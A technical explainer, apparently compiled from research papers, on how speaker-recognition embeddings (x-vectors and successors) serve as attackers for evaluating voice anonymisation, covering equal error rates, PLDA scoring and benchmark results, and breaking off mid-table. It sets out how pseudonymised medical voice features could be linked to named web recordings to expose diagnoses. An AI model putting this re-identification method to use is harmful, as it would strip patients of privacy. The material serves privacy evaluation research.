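# Speaker embeddings as a test of anonymised speech: how well x-vectors and their successors recover identity

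## What it means to recognise a speaker from anonymised speech

Speaker recognition means using a computer to work out who is talking in a recording. Most current systems use a neural network to turn each recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Recordings of the same person get embeddings that lie close together. The best-known embedding is the x-vector, which comes from a hidden layer of a network trained to classify speakers. Voice anonymisation aims to hide who is speaking while keeping the words and other useful information. To test whether a method works, researchers take the role of an attacker and use speaker embeddings to measure how well the altered recordings can still be linked to the right people.

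*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of measurements from 48,226 recordings of 1,370 people in the United States and Canada, most of them patients with voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders. It contains no audio or names, but lists each participant's acoustic features, diagnoses and questionnaire answers under a six-digit pseudonym. Someone with access to these files and a few hundred named recordings from the web, such as podcasts and lectures, could compute the same features from the named recordings and look for the closest matches. A correct match would link a person's name to all the data under their pseudonym, including their diagnoses.

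The attacker here is hypothetical, and only credentialed users who sign an agreement can download the files. The project still withheld speaker embeddings as "highly identifying" and dropped every second time step from some of the features to make speaker identification harder. These steps may not prevent identification, since an attacker could train a network on public speech with the same gaps and compute new embeddings from the remaining features.

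Linkage attacks also work on audio. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who has found a little ordinary speech from one target. The attacker tries to guess which utterances in a public collection of supposedly anonymised speech are the target's.

### What in speech identifies a person

A speaker's voice is recognisable partly because of anatomy. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The range of a person's pitch depends on the mass and length of the folds, as *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) explains, and is typically lower in men than in women. The throat and mouth then filter the sound, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. This gives the sound its spectral envelope, the broad outline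 of energy across frequencies that listeners hear as timbre. The peaks in that outline are the formants. According to the source-filter model, which *FeatureSense* (2025) uses to sort private from harmless features, formants distinguish one vowel from another and also reflect the physiology of the speaker's vocal tract. This overlap is much of what makes anonymisation hard, because flattening the formants to hide the speaker also removes the words.

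The other traits that identify a speaker are habits of speech. Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, list accent and rhythm alongside vocal tract shape and larynx size as traits that make recognition possible. Intonation and choice of words are also habits. A method that replaces only the timbre leaves these habits unchanged. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, ran an accent classifier on 1,300 utterances in 13 English accents. It identified the accent correctly in 57% of the original utterances. After anonymisation by a system that rebuilds speech through a neural audio codec, it was still correct for 28%, compared with 7.7% for guessing. A different system reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the leak depends on the system's design.

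*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Vali and colleagues, 2025) compared how much four cues disclose about a speaker's identity. Embeddings from a speaker recogniser disclosed the most, followed in order by the pattern of speech sounds, linguistic style and pitch. All four disclosed something, and the contributions of independent cues add up, so an attacker doesn't need any single cue to be decisive.

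### From sound to features

A recogniser usually starts from a compact description of the sound, such as filterbank features. To make these, software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures the energy at each frequency within a frame, sums that energy over a set of bands, and takes the logarithm of each sum. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Bensoussan and colleagues used 60 bands and frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech became a grid of about 100 by 60 numbers before they dropped every second frame.

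Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) come from applying a discrete cosine transform to each frame's log band energies, which rewrites them as a sum of smooth waves. The low coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum and the high ones its fine detail. Many systems keep only the low ones, but the transform loses nothing if a system keeps as many coefficients as there were bands. Speaker recognisers have long used MFCCs as input, and standard software can turn them back into approximate audio, though a data holder might take them for harmless statistics because they look abstract.

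### Enrolment, trials and two meanings of "open-set"

The number of features grows with the length of the recording, but an embedding has a fixed size, so a ten-second clip is easy to compare with an hour-long lecture. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems instead use PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis), a statistical model that scores whether two embeddings come from the same speaker.

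An enrolment utterance is a recording whose speaker the attacker knows. A trial utterance is an anonymised recording that the attacker tries to link to a known speaker. Both have fixed roles in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, the field's main benchmark, which has run since 2020. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge as a game. A user anonymises each trial utterance so that it seems to come from another voice, the pseudo-speaker, and an attacker with enrolment speech tries to identify the original speaker. The outcome depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the anonymisation system. The 2024 test set had 438 enrolment utterances from 29 people and 1,496 trial utterances from 40. If a person had several enrolment utterances, the evaluators averaged their embeddings.

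The term "trial" can confuse newcomers because it also means a single comparison between an enrolled speaker and a trial utterance. "Pair" is a clearer word for this comparison. The 2024 test set had 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs.

The attacker can use the embeddings for two tasks. Verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The recogniser computes a similarity score and accepts the match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Identification means deciding which person on a list of enrolled speakers is talking, and the simplest method is to pick whoever scores highest. The attacker with the podcasts wants identification, but most published tests of anonymisation measure verification.

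Researchers use "closed-set" and "open-set" in two senses. The first concerns the people whose speech trained the recogniser. A test is closed-set if every test speaker was among them, and open-set if the test speakers are new. Srivastava and colleagues ran an open-set verification test in this sense, because their 29 enrolled speakers were absent from the training data. The second sense concerns the attacker's list of candidates. Bai and Zhang call identification closed-set if the speaker must be one of the candidates, and open-set if the speaker may be none of them. By that definition, verification is open-set identification with one candidate.

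A test can be open in one sense and closed in the other, as when the network was trained on none of the test speakers but the attacker is guaranteed that the right answer is on the list. The attacker rarely has that guarantee with a real release. In the medical example, most of the 1,370 participants probably have no recording in the attacker's collection, so the best match for each of them would be someone else. In the 2024 challenge data, 11 of the 40 trial speakers match nobody enrolled, and an attacker who always named the top candidate would be wrong about all 11. To do better, the attacker needs a threshold for deciding that none of the candidates match.

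### Two kinds of error and the equal error rate

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is a pair from different speakers that scores high enough to be accepted as the same speaker, and a false rejection is a pair from the same speaker that scores too low. Some papers call these false alarms and misses, or false matches and false non-matches. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-speaker pairs accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of same-speaker pairs rejected. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate, though either can stay the same.

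The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the false acceptance rate, P_fa(θ), equals the false rejection rate, P_miss(θ).

Ten invented scores are enough to see it work. Five pairs come from the same speaker and five from different speakers.

| Score | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | same | same | same | different | same | different | same | different | different | different |

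A threshold of 0.40 accepts every pair that scores at least 0.40. Two of the five different-speaker pairs are wrongly accepted (0.58 and 0.43), a false acceptance rate of 40%, and one of the five same-speaker pairs is wrongly rejected (0.38), a false rejection rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 excludes every different-speaker pair but also rejects two same-speaker pairs (0.51 and 0.38), so the rates become 0% and 40%. At 0.50, one different-speaker pair is wrongly accepted (0.58) and one same-speaker pair is wrongly rejected (0.38). Both rates are then 20%, so the EER is 20%. Any threshold above 0.43 and no higher than 0.51 gives the same result.

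Suppose the trial recordings then go through an anonymisation system and the attacker scores the same ten pairs again. The same-speaker pairs now score 0.61, 0.52, 0.47, 0.33 and 0.29, and the different-speaker pairs score 0.58, 0.49, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.25. The two sets of scores now largely overlap. The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.45, where two of the five pairs in each group are misclassified, so the EER has risen to 40%.

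With five pairs in each group, one pair changes a rate by 20 percentage points. In the 2024 challenge, one same-speaker pair changes it by a tenth of a point. The choice of pairs also affects the EER. The 2024 test compared women only with women and men only with men. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues add mixed-gender pairs, on the grounds that an attacker cannot know whether anonymisation has changed a voice's apparent gender. EERs from the two sets of pairs are therefore not directly comparable.

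An EER of 0% means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. At 50%, the attacker does no better than guessing, because a threshold that accepts half of the same-speaker pairs also accepts half of the different-speaker pairs. Some published tables include values slightly above 50%. These usually reflect random variation in a finite set of pairs and don't indicate extra protection.

Researchers treat a high equal error rate (EER) as a sign of good privacy. Srivastava and colleagues got an EER of 4.31% with x-vectors on unaltered speech, and the closer anonymisation pushes the EER to 50%, the less able the recogniser is to tell speakers apart. The organisers of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge set minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked the systems that met each minimum by how useful the speech remained.

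An EER depends on the recogniser as well as the speech. Bakari and colleagues tested the codec-based system mentioned above with several off-the-shelf embeddings, passing the enrolment speech through the same system first. One embedding, from a variant of ECAPA-TDNN (a 2020 successor to the x-vector network), responded mainly to timbre. It gave an EER of 49.5%, which looks like almost perfect anonymity. Another, designed to capture rhythm, accent and other cues apart from timbre, gave 32.0% on the same speech. The higher figure correctly measured what one recogniser could do, but it badly overstated how well the system hid identity, and a reader with only that figure could not have known. The EER also has other faults as a measure of risk, one of which is that it averages over speakers.

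### Unlinkability, and what it leaves out

These tests check whether anonymised speech is unlinkable. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), international standard 24745, defines biometric references as unlinkable if nobody can connect them with one another or with the people they came from. A biometric reference is a stored sample, template or model of a person's characteristics. The standard mainly concerns login systems and identity databases, where a fingerprint template in one database should not help anyone find the same person in another. Speech researchers have adopted the criterion, including in *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on evaluating and designing speaker anonymisation.

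The definition has two parts, and a release can meet one without the other. In the medical dataset, all of a participant's recordings carry the same pseudonym, which links them so that researchers can follow a patient across sessions. Anonymisation can then protect only the link to a name, and an attacker can use every recording under the pseudonym to try to recover that link.

Read literally, the standard makes unlinkability all or nothing. *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a matter of degree. It defines two templates as linkable to a certain degree if there is some method of deciding that they are more likely to come from the same origin than from different ones. One working attack is enough to prove a link, so anyone claiming anonymity has a heavy burden of proof, because showing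 that one attack fails does not rule out others.

Making voices unlinkable also doesn't hide what speakers say. A speaker who gives her name and street in a recording is identifiable however well the system disguises her voice, and the challenge requires systems to keep the words intact. Tomashenko and colleagues treat the removal of revealing content and background sounds as separate tasks that full privacy also requires. Bensoussan and colleagues also handled voice and content separately. For recordings in which participants spoke freely, they released pitch and loudness but withheld transcripts, spectrograms and anything else from which one could recover the words, pending further review. This protects a name spoken aloud but doesn't make the speaker anonymous, because pitch alone reveals a little about who is talking. Even in a transcript with every name deleted, the style of the sentences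 can help to identify the speaker.

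## How an x-vector system is trained and how accurate it is

An attacker who cannot recognise people from ordinary speech is unlikely to recognise them from anonymised speech, so this section starts with the recogniser. The original x-vector network, which Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018) described in *X-vectors* and released with the Kaldi speech toolkit, is small and simple by current standards. Like later systems, it processes short stretches of sound, pools the results over the whole recording, and is trained to identify the speaker.

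### The original network, layer by layer

The input is 24 filterbank features per frame. Software first drops the frames without speech and subtracts a running average over up to three seconds, which reduces the constant distortion from a microphone or telephone line. In the table, t is the current frame, T is the number of frames in the recording and N is the number of training speakers.

| Layer | Input | Frames spanned | Values in → out |
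|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | features at t−2 to t+2 | 5 | 120 → 512 |
| Frame 2 | frame 1 at t−2, t, t+2 | 9 | 1,536 → 512 |
| Frame 3 | frame 2 at t−3, t, t+3 | 15 | 1,536 → 512 |
| Frame 4 | frame 3 at t | 15 | 512 → 512 |
| Frame 5 | frame 4 at t | 15 | 512 → 1,500 |
| Statistics pooling | frame 5 at every t | T | 1,500 × T → 3,000 |
| Segment 6 | pooled values | T | 3,000 → 512 |
| Segment 7 | segment 6 | T | 512 → 512 |
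| Softmax | segment 7 | T | 512 → N |

Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and, except in the pooling and softmax layers, sets negative results to zero. The first layer takes 120 inputs, 24 values from each of five frames. The second combines three outputs of the first, whose overlapping five-frame windows together span nine frames. The third widens the span to 15 frames, which at one frame every 10 milliseconds is about a sixth of a second, roughly a syllable. The fourth and fifth layers recombine their inputs without widening the span.

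The pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of each of the 1,500 values over all frames, which gives 3,000 numbers whatever the length of the recording. These numbers would be the same if the fifth layer's outputs came in any other order over time, so an x-vector keeps little of how a sentence unfolds over several seconds. This fits Bakari and colleagues' finding that some embeddings respond mainly to timbre.

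Segment 6 compresses the 3,000 values to 512, and these, read off before negative values become zero, are the x-vector. Segment 7 and the softmax layer exist only for training. The softmax turns one raw score z per training speaker into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The training loss is −log p(k) for the correct speaker k. Each training example is a chunk of speech, averaging about three seconds, with a speaker label. The earlier d-vector design put a speaker label on every frame. As Bai and Zhang explain, the x-vector network has one label for the whole utterance, so the frame layers, the pooling and the later layers all train together. Without segment 7 and the softmax, the network has 4.2 million parameters, more than a third of them in segment 6.

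### Why it separates people it was never trained on

The softmax layer can only identify training speakers, but the layers beneath it are also useful for new speakers. The usual explanation is that the embedding has too few values to use a separate one for each training speaker. Snyder and colleagues trained on roughly 7,000 speakers, with an embedding of 512 values. Each value has to help distinguish many speakers, so it comes to reflect something that varies across people in general. A new speaker gets a new combination of the same values, which stays fairly consistent from one recording to the next.

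This argument gives a reason to expect generalisation, but open-set tests are needed to show whether it happens. When Snyder and colleagues added VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, to the training data for their tests, they found 60 people who also appeared in one of the test sets and removed them from the training data. They did use development recordings from both test collections to centre the embeddings and normalise the scores, which adapted the recogniser somewhat to the recording conditions, but not to the test speakers.

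If most of a speaker's training recordings come from one telephone, a network can get the label right by recognising the telephone. Adding noise and reverberation helps prevent this. Snyder and colleagues kept the clean recordings and made two altered copies of each, picking one of four treatments at random for each copy: a babble of three to seven other voices, music, assorted noises, or simulated room echo. The babble was 13 to 20 decibels quieter than the speech, while the noises could be as loud as the speech. All copies keep the original label, which makes cues from the room or the line less reliable relative to cues from the voice.

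The comparison was with i-vectors, the standard embedding of the time. An i-vector system starts with a statistical model of speech in general, a mixture of 2,048 Gaussian distributions. It describes a recording by how far the means of those distributions must shift to fit it:

M = m + Tw

Here m is the long list of average means, M is the list for this recording, T is a matrix learned from data, and w is a short vector. The i-vector is the estimate of w, which has 600 numbers in this case. The system learns T without speaker labels, so T captures differences between rooms and telephones as well as between speakers.

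Snyder and colleagues tested on English speech from videos (Speakers in the Wild) and on the Cantonese telephone calls in the 2016 speaker recognition evaluation (SRE16) run by NIST, the US standards institute. The table gives EERs in percent, with Speakers in the Wild before the slash and Cantonese after it. The "bottleneck" i-vector adds features from a speech recognition network, which must be trained on transcribed speech.

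| Training | Acoustic i-vector | Bottleneck i-vector | x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 9.29 / 9.23 | 9.10 / 9.68 | 9.40 / 8.00 |
| Altered copies for PLDA only | 8.64 / 8.92 | 8.00 / 8.82 | 7.56 / 7.45 |
| Altered copies for the embedding only | 8.89 / 9.20 | 7.27 / 8.89 | 7.19 / 6.29 |
| Altered copies for both | 8.04 / 8.95 | 6.49 / 8.29 | 6.00 / 5.86 |
| Both, plus VoxCeleb | 7.45 / 9.23 | 6.09 / 8.12 | 4.16 / 5.71 |

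Without the altered copies, the x-vector was no better than the i-vectors on English video. Much of its advantage came from the added noise, and the extra speakers increased it further. Training T on altered copies helped the acoustic i-vector little, probably because that training uses no speaker labels and so cannot separate noise from voice.

Accuracy also varied a lot between languages. *NIST SRE 2016 Xvector Recipe* (2017), the developers' notes to the released model, gives an EER of 4.89% for Cantonese and 12.29% for Tagalog. The model was trained mostly on English data.

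### Comparing two embeddings

Cosine similarity is the simpler of the two common scores. For an enrolment embedding a and a trial embedding b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the vectors value by value and adds the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose embeddings had three values and the enrolled speaker's was (2, 1, 2). One trial recording gives (1, 2, 2) and another gives (−1, 2, 2). All three vectors have length 3. For the first trial the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For the second they add up to −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, and the similarity is 0.44. A threshold of 0.6 would accept the first and reject the second. Doubling every value in an embedding leaves the score unchanged.

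Cosine similarity treats every value as equally informative. PLDA instead learns from labelled recordings which directions are stable within a speaker. The version in *Anonymizing Speech*, known as two-covariance PLDA, assumes that each embedding is a sum of three parts:

x = μ + y + ε

The overall mean is μ. The speaker's own offset y is the same in all of that person's recordings and has covariance B across speakers. The remainder ε is new for each recording and has covariance W. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the two embeddings are if they share one y with how probable they are if each has its own:

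score = log [ p(x_e, x_t | same speaker) / ( p(x_e) p(x_t) ) ]

A suitable change of coordinates makes the dimensions independent, so that the score is a sum over them. *Back-ends Selection for Deep Speaker Embeddings* (2022) gives this form, and it can be rearranged so that the contribution of one dimension is

½ log[ (ψ+1)² / (2ψ+1) ] + ½ · ψ[ 2uv − ψ(u−v)² ] / [ (ψ+1)(2ψ+1) ]

where u and v are the two recordings' values in that dimension and ψ is the variance between speakers divided by the variance within a speaker. Take ψ = 4. If both recordings have the value 2, the contribution is +0.87. If both have the value 0, the average, it is only +0.51, because many people are average. If one has 2 and the other −2, it is −2.69, odds of about 15 to 1 against a single speaker. So PLDA gives more credit for sharing an unusual trait than for sharing a common one.

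PLDA ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does if every dimension has the same ψ and all embeddings have the same length, because then only the products uv differ from pair to pair. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) contains a proof.

The choice of score depends on how the network was trained. *On deep speaker embeddings for text-independent speaker recognition* (2018) recommends PLDA instead of cosine similarity for networks trained with a plain softmax loss, which does not directly train the angles between embeddings. Snyder and colleagues reduced their x-vectors from 512 values to 150 with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate speakers, then scaled them to equal length and applied PLDA.

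PLDA needs training data that resembles the test data. *Analysis of DNN Speech Signal Enhancement for Robust Speaker Recognition* (Novotný, Plchot and colleagues, 2018) describes adding noisy and reverberant copies to the PLDA training set so that the within-speaker variation, W, includes the effects of noise and reverberation. Anonymisation also changes W and the between-speaker variation, B, which is one reason for a serious attacker to retrain on anonymised speech.

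Many systems finish with score normalisation. They score each recording against a cohort of unrelated speakers and express the raw score relative to those cohort scores. This corrects for recordings that resemble everybody.

### ECAPA-TDNN

*ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) kept the overall design of frame layers, pooling and training on speaker labels, but rebuilt most of the components. Its system takes 80 values per frame as input and produces a 192-value embedding.

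Channel attention lets the whole recording influence each frame, whereas in the original network each output before the pooling depended on at most 15 frames. A channel is one of the 512 or 1,024 values that a frame layer outputs. The network averages each channel over time and feeds the averages through two small layers, which produce a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel. It then multiplies the channel by that weight in every frame. Channel attention was the most valuable change, and removing it from the smaller of the two models raised the EER from 1.01% to 1.27%.

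Multi-layer aggregation passes the outputs of all the main frame blocks to the pooling stage, whereas the x-vector network passed only the last. Simple features from early layers can carry information about the speaker that later layers discard. Without aggregation, the EER was 1.10%.

Attentive pooling replaces the plain mean and standard deviation with weighted ones. For channel c, frame t gets a weight α(t,c), and the weights for each channel add up to 1 over the recording:

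mean(c) = Σ_t α(t,c) h(t,c)

standard deviation(c) = √[ Σ_t α(t,c) h(t,c)² − mean(c)² ]

Here h(t,c) is the value of channel c at frame t. Because each channel has its own weights, one channel can draw mostly on vowels and another mostly on consonants. Using a single set of weights for all channels, as earlier networks did, gave 1.12%.

The loss function changed as well. Each training speaker k has a direction in the embedding space, and θ_k is the angle between that direction and the embedding of the current example. For an example from speaker y, the loss is

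−log { exp[s cos(θ_y + m)] / ( exp[s cos(θ_y + m)] + Σ_{k≠y} exp[s cos θ_k] ) }

with a scale s of 30 and a margin m of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. An embedding 40 degrees from its own speaker's direction counts as if it were 51 degrees away. To keep the loss low, the network has to pull each speaker's recordings into a tighter bundle than correct classification alone would require. The loss works on angles, and so does cosine similarity, so ECAPA-TDNN can do without PLDA. That makes it convenient for testing anonymisation, since there is one less component to fit.

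Desplanques and colleagues trained their models on 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2 and tested them on VoxCeleb1, which has no speakers in common with it. Their larger model reached an equal error rate of 0.87%, against 1.26% for an enlarged and improved x-vector network trained on the same data.

### Self-supervised front ends

Speech labelled by speaker is scarce, so self-supervised models learn from unlabelled speech, which is plentiful. They typically do this by predicting hidden stretches of a recording. WavLM, one of the most widely used for speaker recognition, also learns to recover speech from noisy input. This training uses no speaker labels, so speaker recognition requires a second network that processes WavLM's output.

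*Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to use WavLM for speaker verification. The large version of WavLM has 24 layers, each of which outputs 1,024 values per frame. The system takes a weighted average of these outputs and the initial features, learning the weights during training, and feeds the result to an ECAPA-TDNN in place of filterbanks or MFCCs. The builder can either freeze WavLM and train only the ECAPA-TDNN, or fine-tune everything, which means updating about 316 million parameters.

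Fine-tuning WavLM rather than freezing it makes a large difference. On VoxCeleb1-O, the original VoxCeleb1 test list, Jin and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.85% for the frozen version, barely better than ECAPA-TDNN on its own, and 0.38% for the fine-tuned version. Their own method, which adds 2,864 trainable parameters to the frozen model, reaches 0.66%.

The lowest VoxCeleb error rates come from a different front end, a model with about 600 million parameters trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. In *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, Li, Cheng and Li (2025) first trained a speaker network on top of the frozen model, then fine-tuned both, and finished with longer clips and a larger margin in the loss. The EER on VoxCeleb1-O was 0.12%, or about 45 errors in the list's 37,720 pairs. A version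 with about a fifth of the parameters reached 0.18%.

Low error rates do not strictly require large self-supervised models. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, cite an EER of 0.29% for ReDimNet2, a network with 12.3 million parameters that works from spectrograms. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports 8.8% on the same list for an earlier method, i-vectors with PLDA. The table adds results for VoxCeleb1-H, a harder list that pairs speakers of the same sex and nationality.

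| Recogniser | VoxCeleb1-O EER | VoxCeleb1-H EER | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector with PLDA | 8.8% | – | *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* |
| Enlarged x-vector network | 1.26% | 2.35% | Desplanques and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.87% | 2.12% | Desplanques and colleagues |
| WavLM, frozen, with ECAPA-TDNN | 0.85% | 2.06% | Jin and colleagues |
| WavLM, fine-tuned, with ECAPA-TDNN | 0.38% | 0.98% | Jin and colleagues |
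| ReDimNet2 | 0.29% | 0.99% | Borodin and colleagues |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 0.12% | 0.55% | Li and colleagues |

The systems in the table differ in training data as well as architecture. The i-vector system was trained on VoxCeleb1, which is smaller than VoxCeleb2, while the w2v-BERT 2.0 system was trained on both VoxCeleb2 and VoxBlink2, another large set of YouTube speech.

### Accuracy away from the benchmark

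VoxCeleb consists of celebrities talking in online videos, and recognisers trained on it do much worse elsewhere. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 public models on 9.15 million pairs covering 11 kinds of condition. The best model, based on w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average EER of 9.96%. Three versions of ECAPA-TDNN averaged between 13.6% and 14.3%, and an x-vector model averaged 23.35%.

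The x-vector figure probably understates the system's accuracy, since Shangguan and colleagues scored every model with cosine similarity rather than PLDA. The 25.16% for a public WavLM model, which had only VoxCeleb1 as labelled training data, was more surprising. A tester can't assume that a modern front end makes a recogniser strong.

The hardest condition was a change of genre, such as from an interview to a song, where even the leading models had EERs of 26% to 27%. Accent and dialect came next, at 20% to 22%. According to the benchmark paper, these groups mix several difficulties, so the figures don't isolate the effect of genre or accent.

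The 18 models were less accurate on shorter recordings. Their average EER on VoxCeleb clips fell from 31.2% at half a second to 4.7% at three seconds, and on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese celebrity speech, from 36.1% to 15.6%. Special training helps with very short clips but doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) describes a method that cut the EER on one-second clips by more than half, to 8.33%.

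A few seconds of speech can be enough for a well-trained recogniser, though. Borodin and colleagues ran the public ReDimNet2 model on four-second windows and got an error rate of 1.60%, far above the published 0.29% for full recordings. After further training on seven speech collections, with longer clips at the end, the same network reached 0.35% on four-second windows. A lack of information in four seconds of speech therefore doesn't fully explain the poor first result.

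Enrolment and trial speech often come through different microphones, telephone lines or compression formats, a problem called channel mismatch. Borodin and colleagues used codecs, filters, noise and echo to make 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1-O recordings, then pooled all the scores under one threshold. The public model had an EER of 7.21%, and their model, retrained on the same kinds of distortion, had an EER of 1.99%.

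Speaker recognition systems make more errors in real rooms than on speech with simulated distortion. *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (2026) reports tests on children and adults talking over classroom babble. The best system, a WavLM-based model trained on classroom speech, had an average EER of 15.4%, and an off-the-shelf ECAPA-TDNN had roughly 20%.

A tester needs a recogniser's EER on the original recordings to interpret its EER on the anonymised versions. An EER of 25% after anonymisation is a much smaller change from 15% than from 1%.

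**Speech disorders.** None of the 11 conditions in OpenSVBench is disordered speech, so its averages are a poor guide to the patients in Bridge2AI-Voice. A disorder can make a voice unusual, and under the PLDA formula a shared unusual trait is strong evidence that two recordings come from the same speaker. But hoarseness or tremor can also change from day to day or with treatment, which makes two recordings of one patient less alike. Recognisers trained mostly on celebrities' speech may also handle such voices badly. The net effect may well differ between disorders. Measuring the EER on the patients' own unaltered speech, with enrolment and trial recordings from different days, would show the effect for a given dataset.

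### What x-vectors contain besides identity

Training teaches an x-vector network to tell speakers apart but doesn't force it to discard other information. In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019) tested what else the embeddings contain. They computed embeddings from recordings of 62 speakers saying short phrases, then trained a small neural network to predict some other property from the embedding alone, which it can do only if the embedding contains information about that property.

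The classifier predicted gender with close to 99% accuracy. Less expectedly, it could also recognise phrases. For ten phrases that many of the speakers had read, it found 85% of the utterances of a phrase from 512-value x-vectors, and it was right 77% of the time when it assigned an utterance to a phrase. The figures for i-vectors of the same size were 74% and 64%. The classifier could also estimate the length of most utterances to within half a second.

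A classifier using the embeddings picked the right recording session from more than 800 about 45% of the time. Most of its mistakes were other sessions with the same speaker, but the speakers averaged 13 sessions each, so identity alone could not explain that score. The embeddings must also have contained information about the microphone, the room or the words.

Some of these results need discounting. Each recording appeared in four versions, one clean and three with added sound, and a random split can put one version in the training data and another in the test data. This overlap would make phrases and sessions look easier to recognise than they are. Accuracy on speaking rate was close to 100%, but the rates were artificial (0.5, 1 and 1.5 times normal speed). Changing a recording's speed this way also shifts its pitch so much that Li and colleagues treat sped-up and slowed-down copies as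 new speakers in training.

X-vectors also carry usable information about a speaker's emotions. *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (Parra-Gallego and Orozco-Arroyave, 2021) reviews earlier work in which a speaker recogniser adapted to emotions correctly classified the emotion in up to 70.3% of utterances from a set of acted conversations. In the paper's own tests on standard emotion datasets, a conventional set of 1,584 acoustic measures did better than x-vectors.

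Raj and colleagues found that training with added noise made it harder to tell from an x-vector what kind of background sound a recording had, but the common phrases could still be identified. Two recordings can therefore score as similar partly because they contain the same sentence, and an attacker who appears to recognise a voice may be partly recognising the words.

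## Testing features that were meant to carry no identity

The features that speech recognisers use to represent words contain traces of the speaker, just as x-vectors contain traces of the words spoken. Several privacy schemes assume that these features contain no trace of the speaker. For example, a phone might send them to a company instead of audio, or an anonymisation system might keep them and change only the voice. The direct way to test this assumption is to train a speaker recogniser on the features and measure how well it separates people who were not in its training data.

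### An encoder trained against a speaker classifier

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, considered a speech recogniser for voice assistants in which an encoder on the user's phone turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, φ, and decoders on the company's servers turn φ into text. If φ held the words and nothing about the voice, the company could transcribe speech without being able to identify the speaker.

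Ordinary training for transcription does not penalise an encoder for leaving identity in φ. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attached another network, the speaker-adversarial branch, which takes φ and tries to name which of 251 training speakers is talking. The branch and the encoder train against each other:

min over θe, θd; max over θs:  L_asr(θe, θd) − α · L_spk(θe, θs)

Here θe, θd and θs are the parameters of the encoder, the decoders and the branch. L_asr is the transcription loss, and L_spk is the branch's loss, −log p(k) for the correct speaker k. The branch maximises −α · L_spk, which reduces L_spk and makes it better at identifying speakers. The encoder minimises the whole expression, so it tries to increase L_spk while keeping L_asr small. The weight α sets how strongly the encoder is trained to hide the speaker, and α = 0 gives an ordinary speech recogniser.

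A trick called gradient reversal makes it possible to train everything together. Training normally works backwards from the loss and computes how each parameter should change to reduce it. The gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the branch. It passes φ forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the branch's correction. With step size η, the updates are

θs ← θs − η · ∂L_spk/∂θs

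θe ← θe − η · (∂L_asr/∂θe − α · ∂L_spk/∂θe)

To make the branch a competent adversary for the encoder, the researchers first trained the speech recogniser on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and then the branch alone on about 100 hours from the 251 speakers. Next, they trained the two against each other. Finally, they froze the encoder and trained the branch for five more passes through the data, so that a low score would not just mean that the branch had failed to keep up with changes in the encoder.

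They then ran two tests. The closed-set test used two held-out utterances from each of the 251 speakers and counted how often the branch identified the speaker correctly. The open-set test was speaker verification with 29 new people enrolled. For this they trained a new x-vector network and PLDA on the encoded features, using several hundred thousand utterances with added noise and echo. Word error rate (WER) is the number of transcription mistakes as a share of the words spoken.

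| Features | WER | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set EER | EER, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbanks | – | 93.1% | 5.72% | 3.34% / 7.48% |
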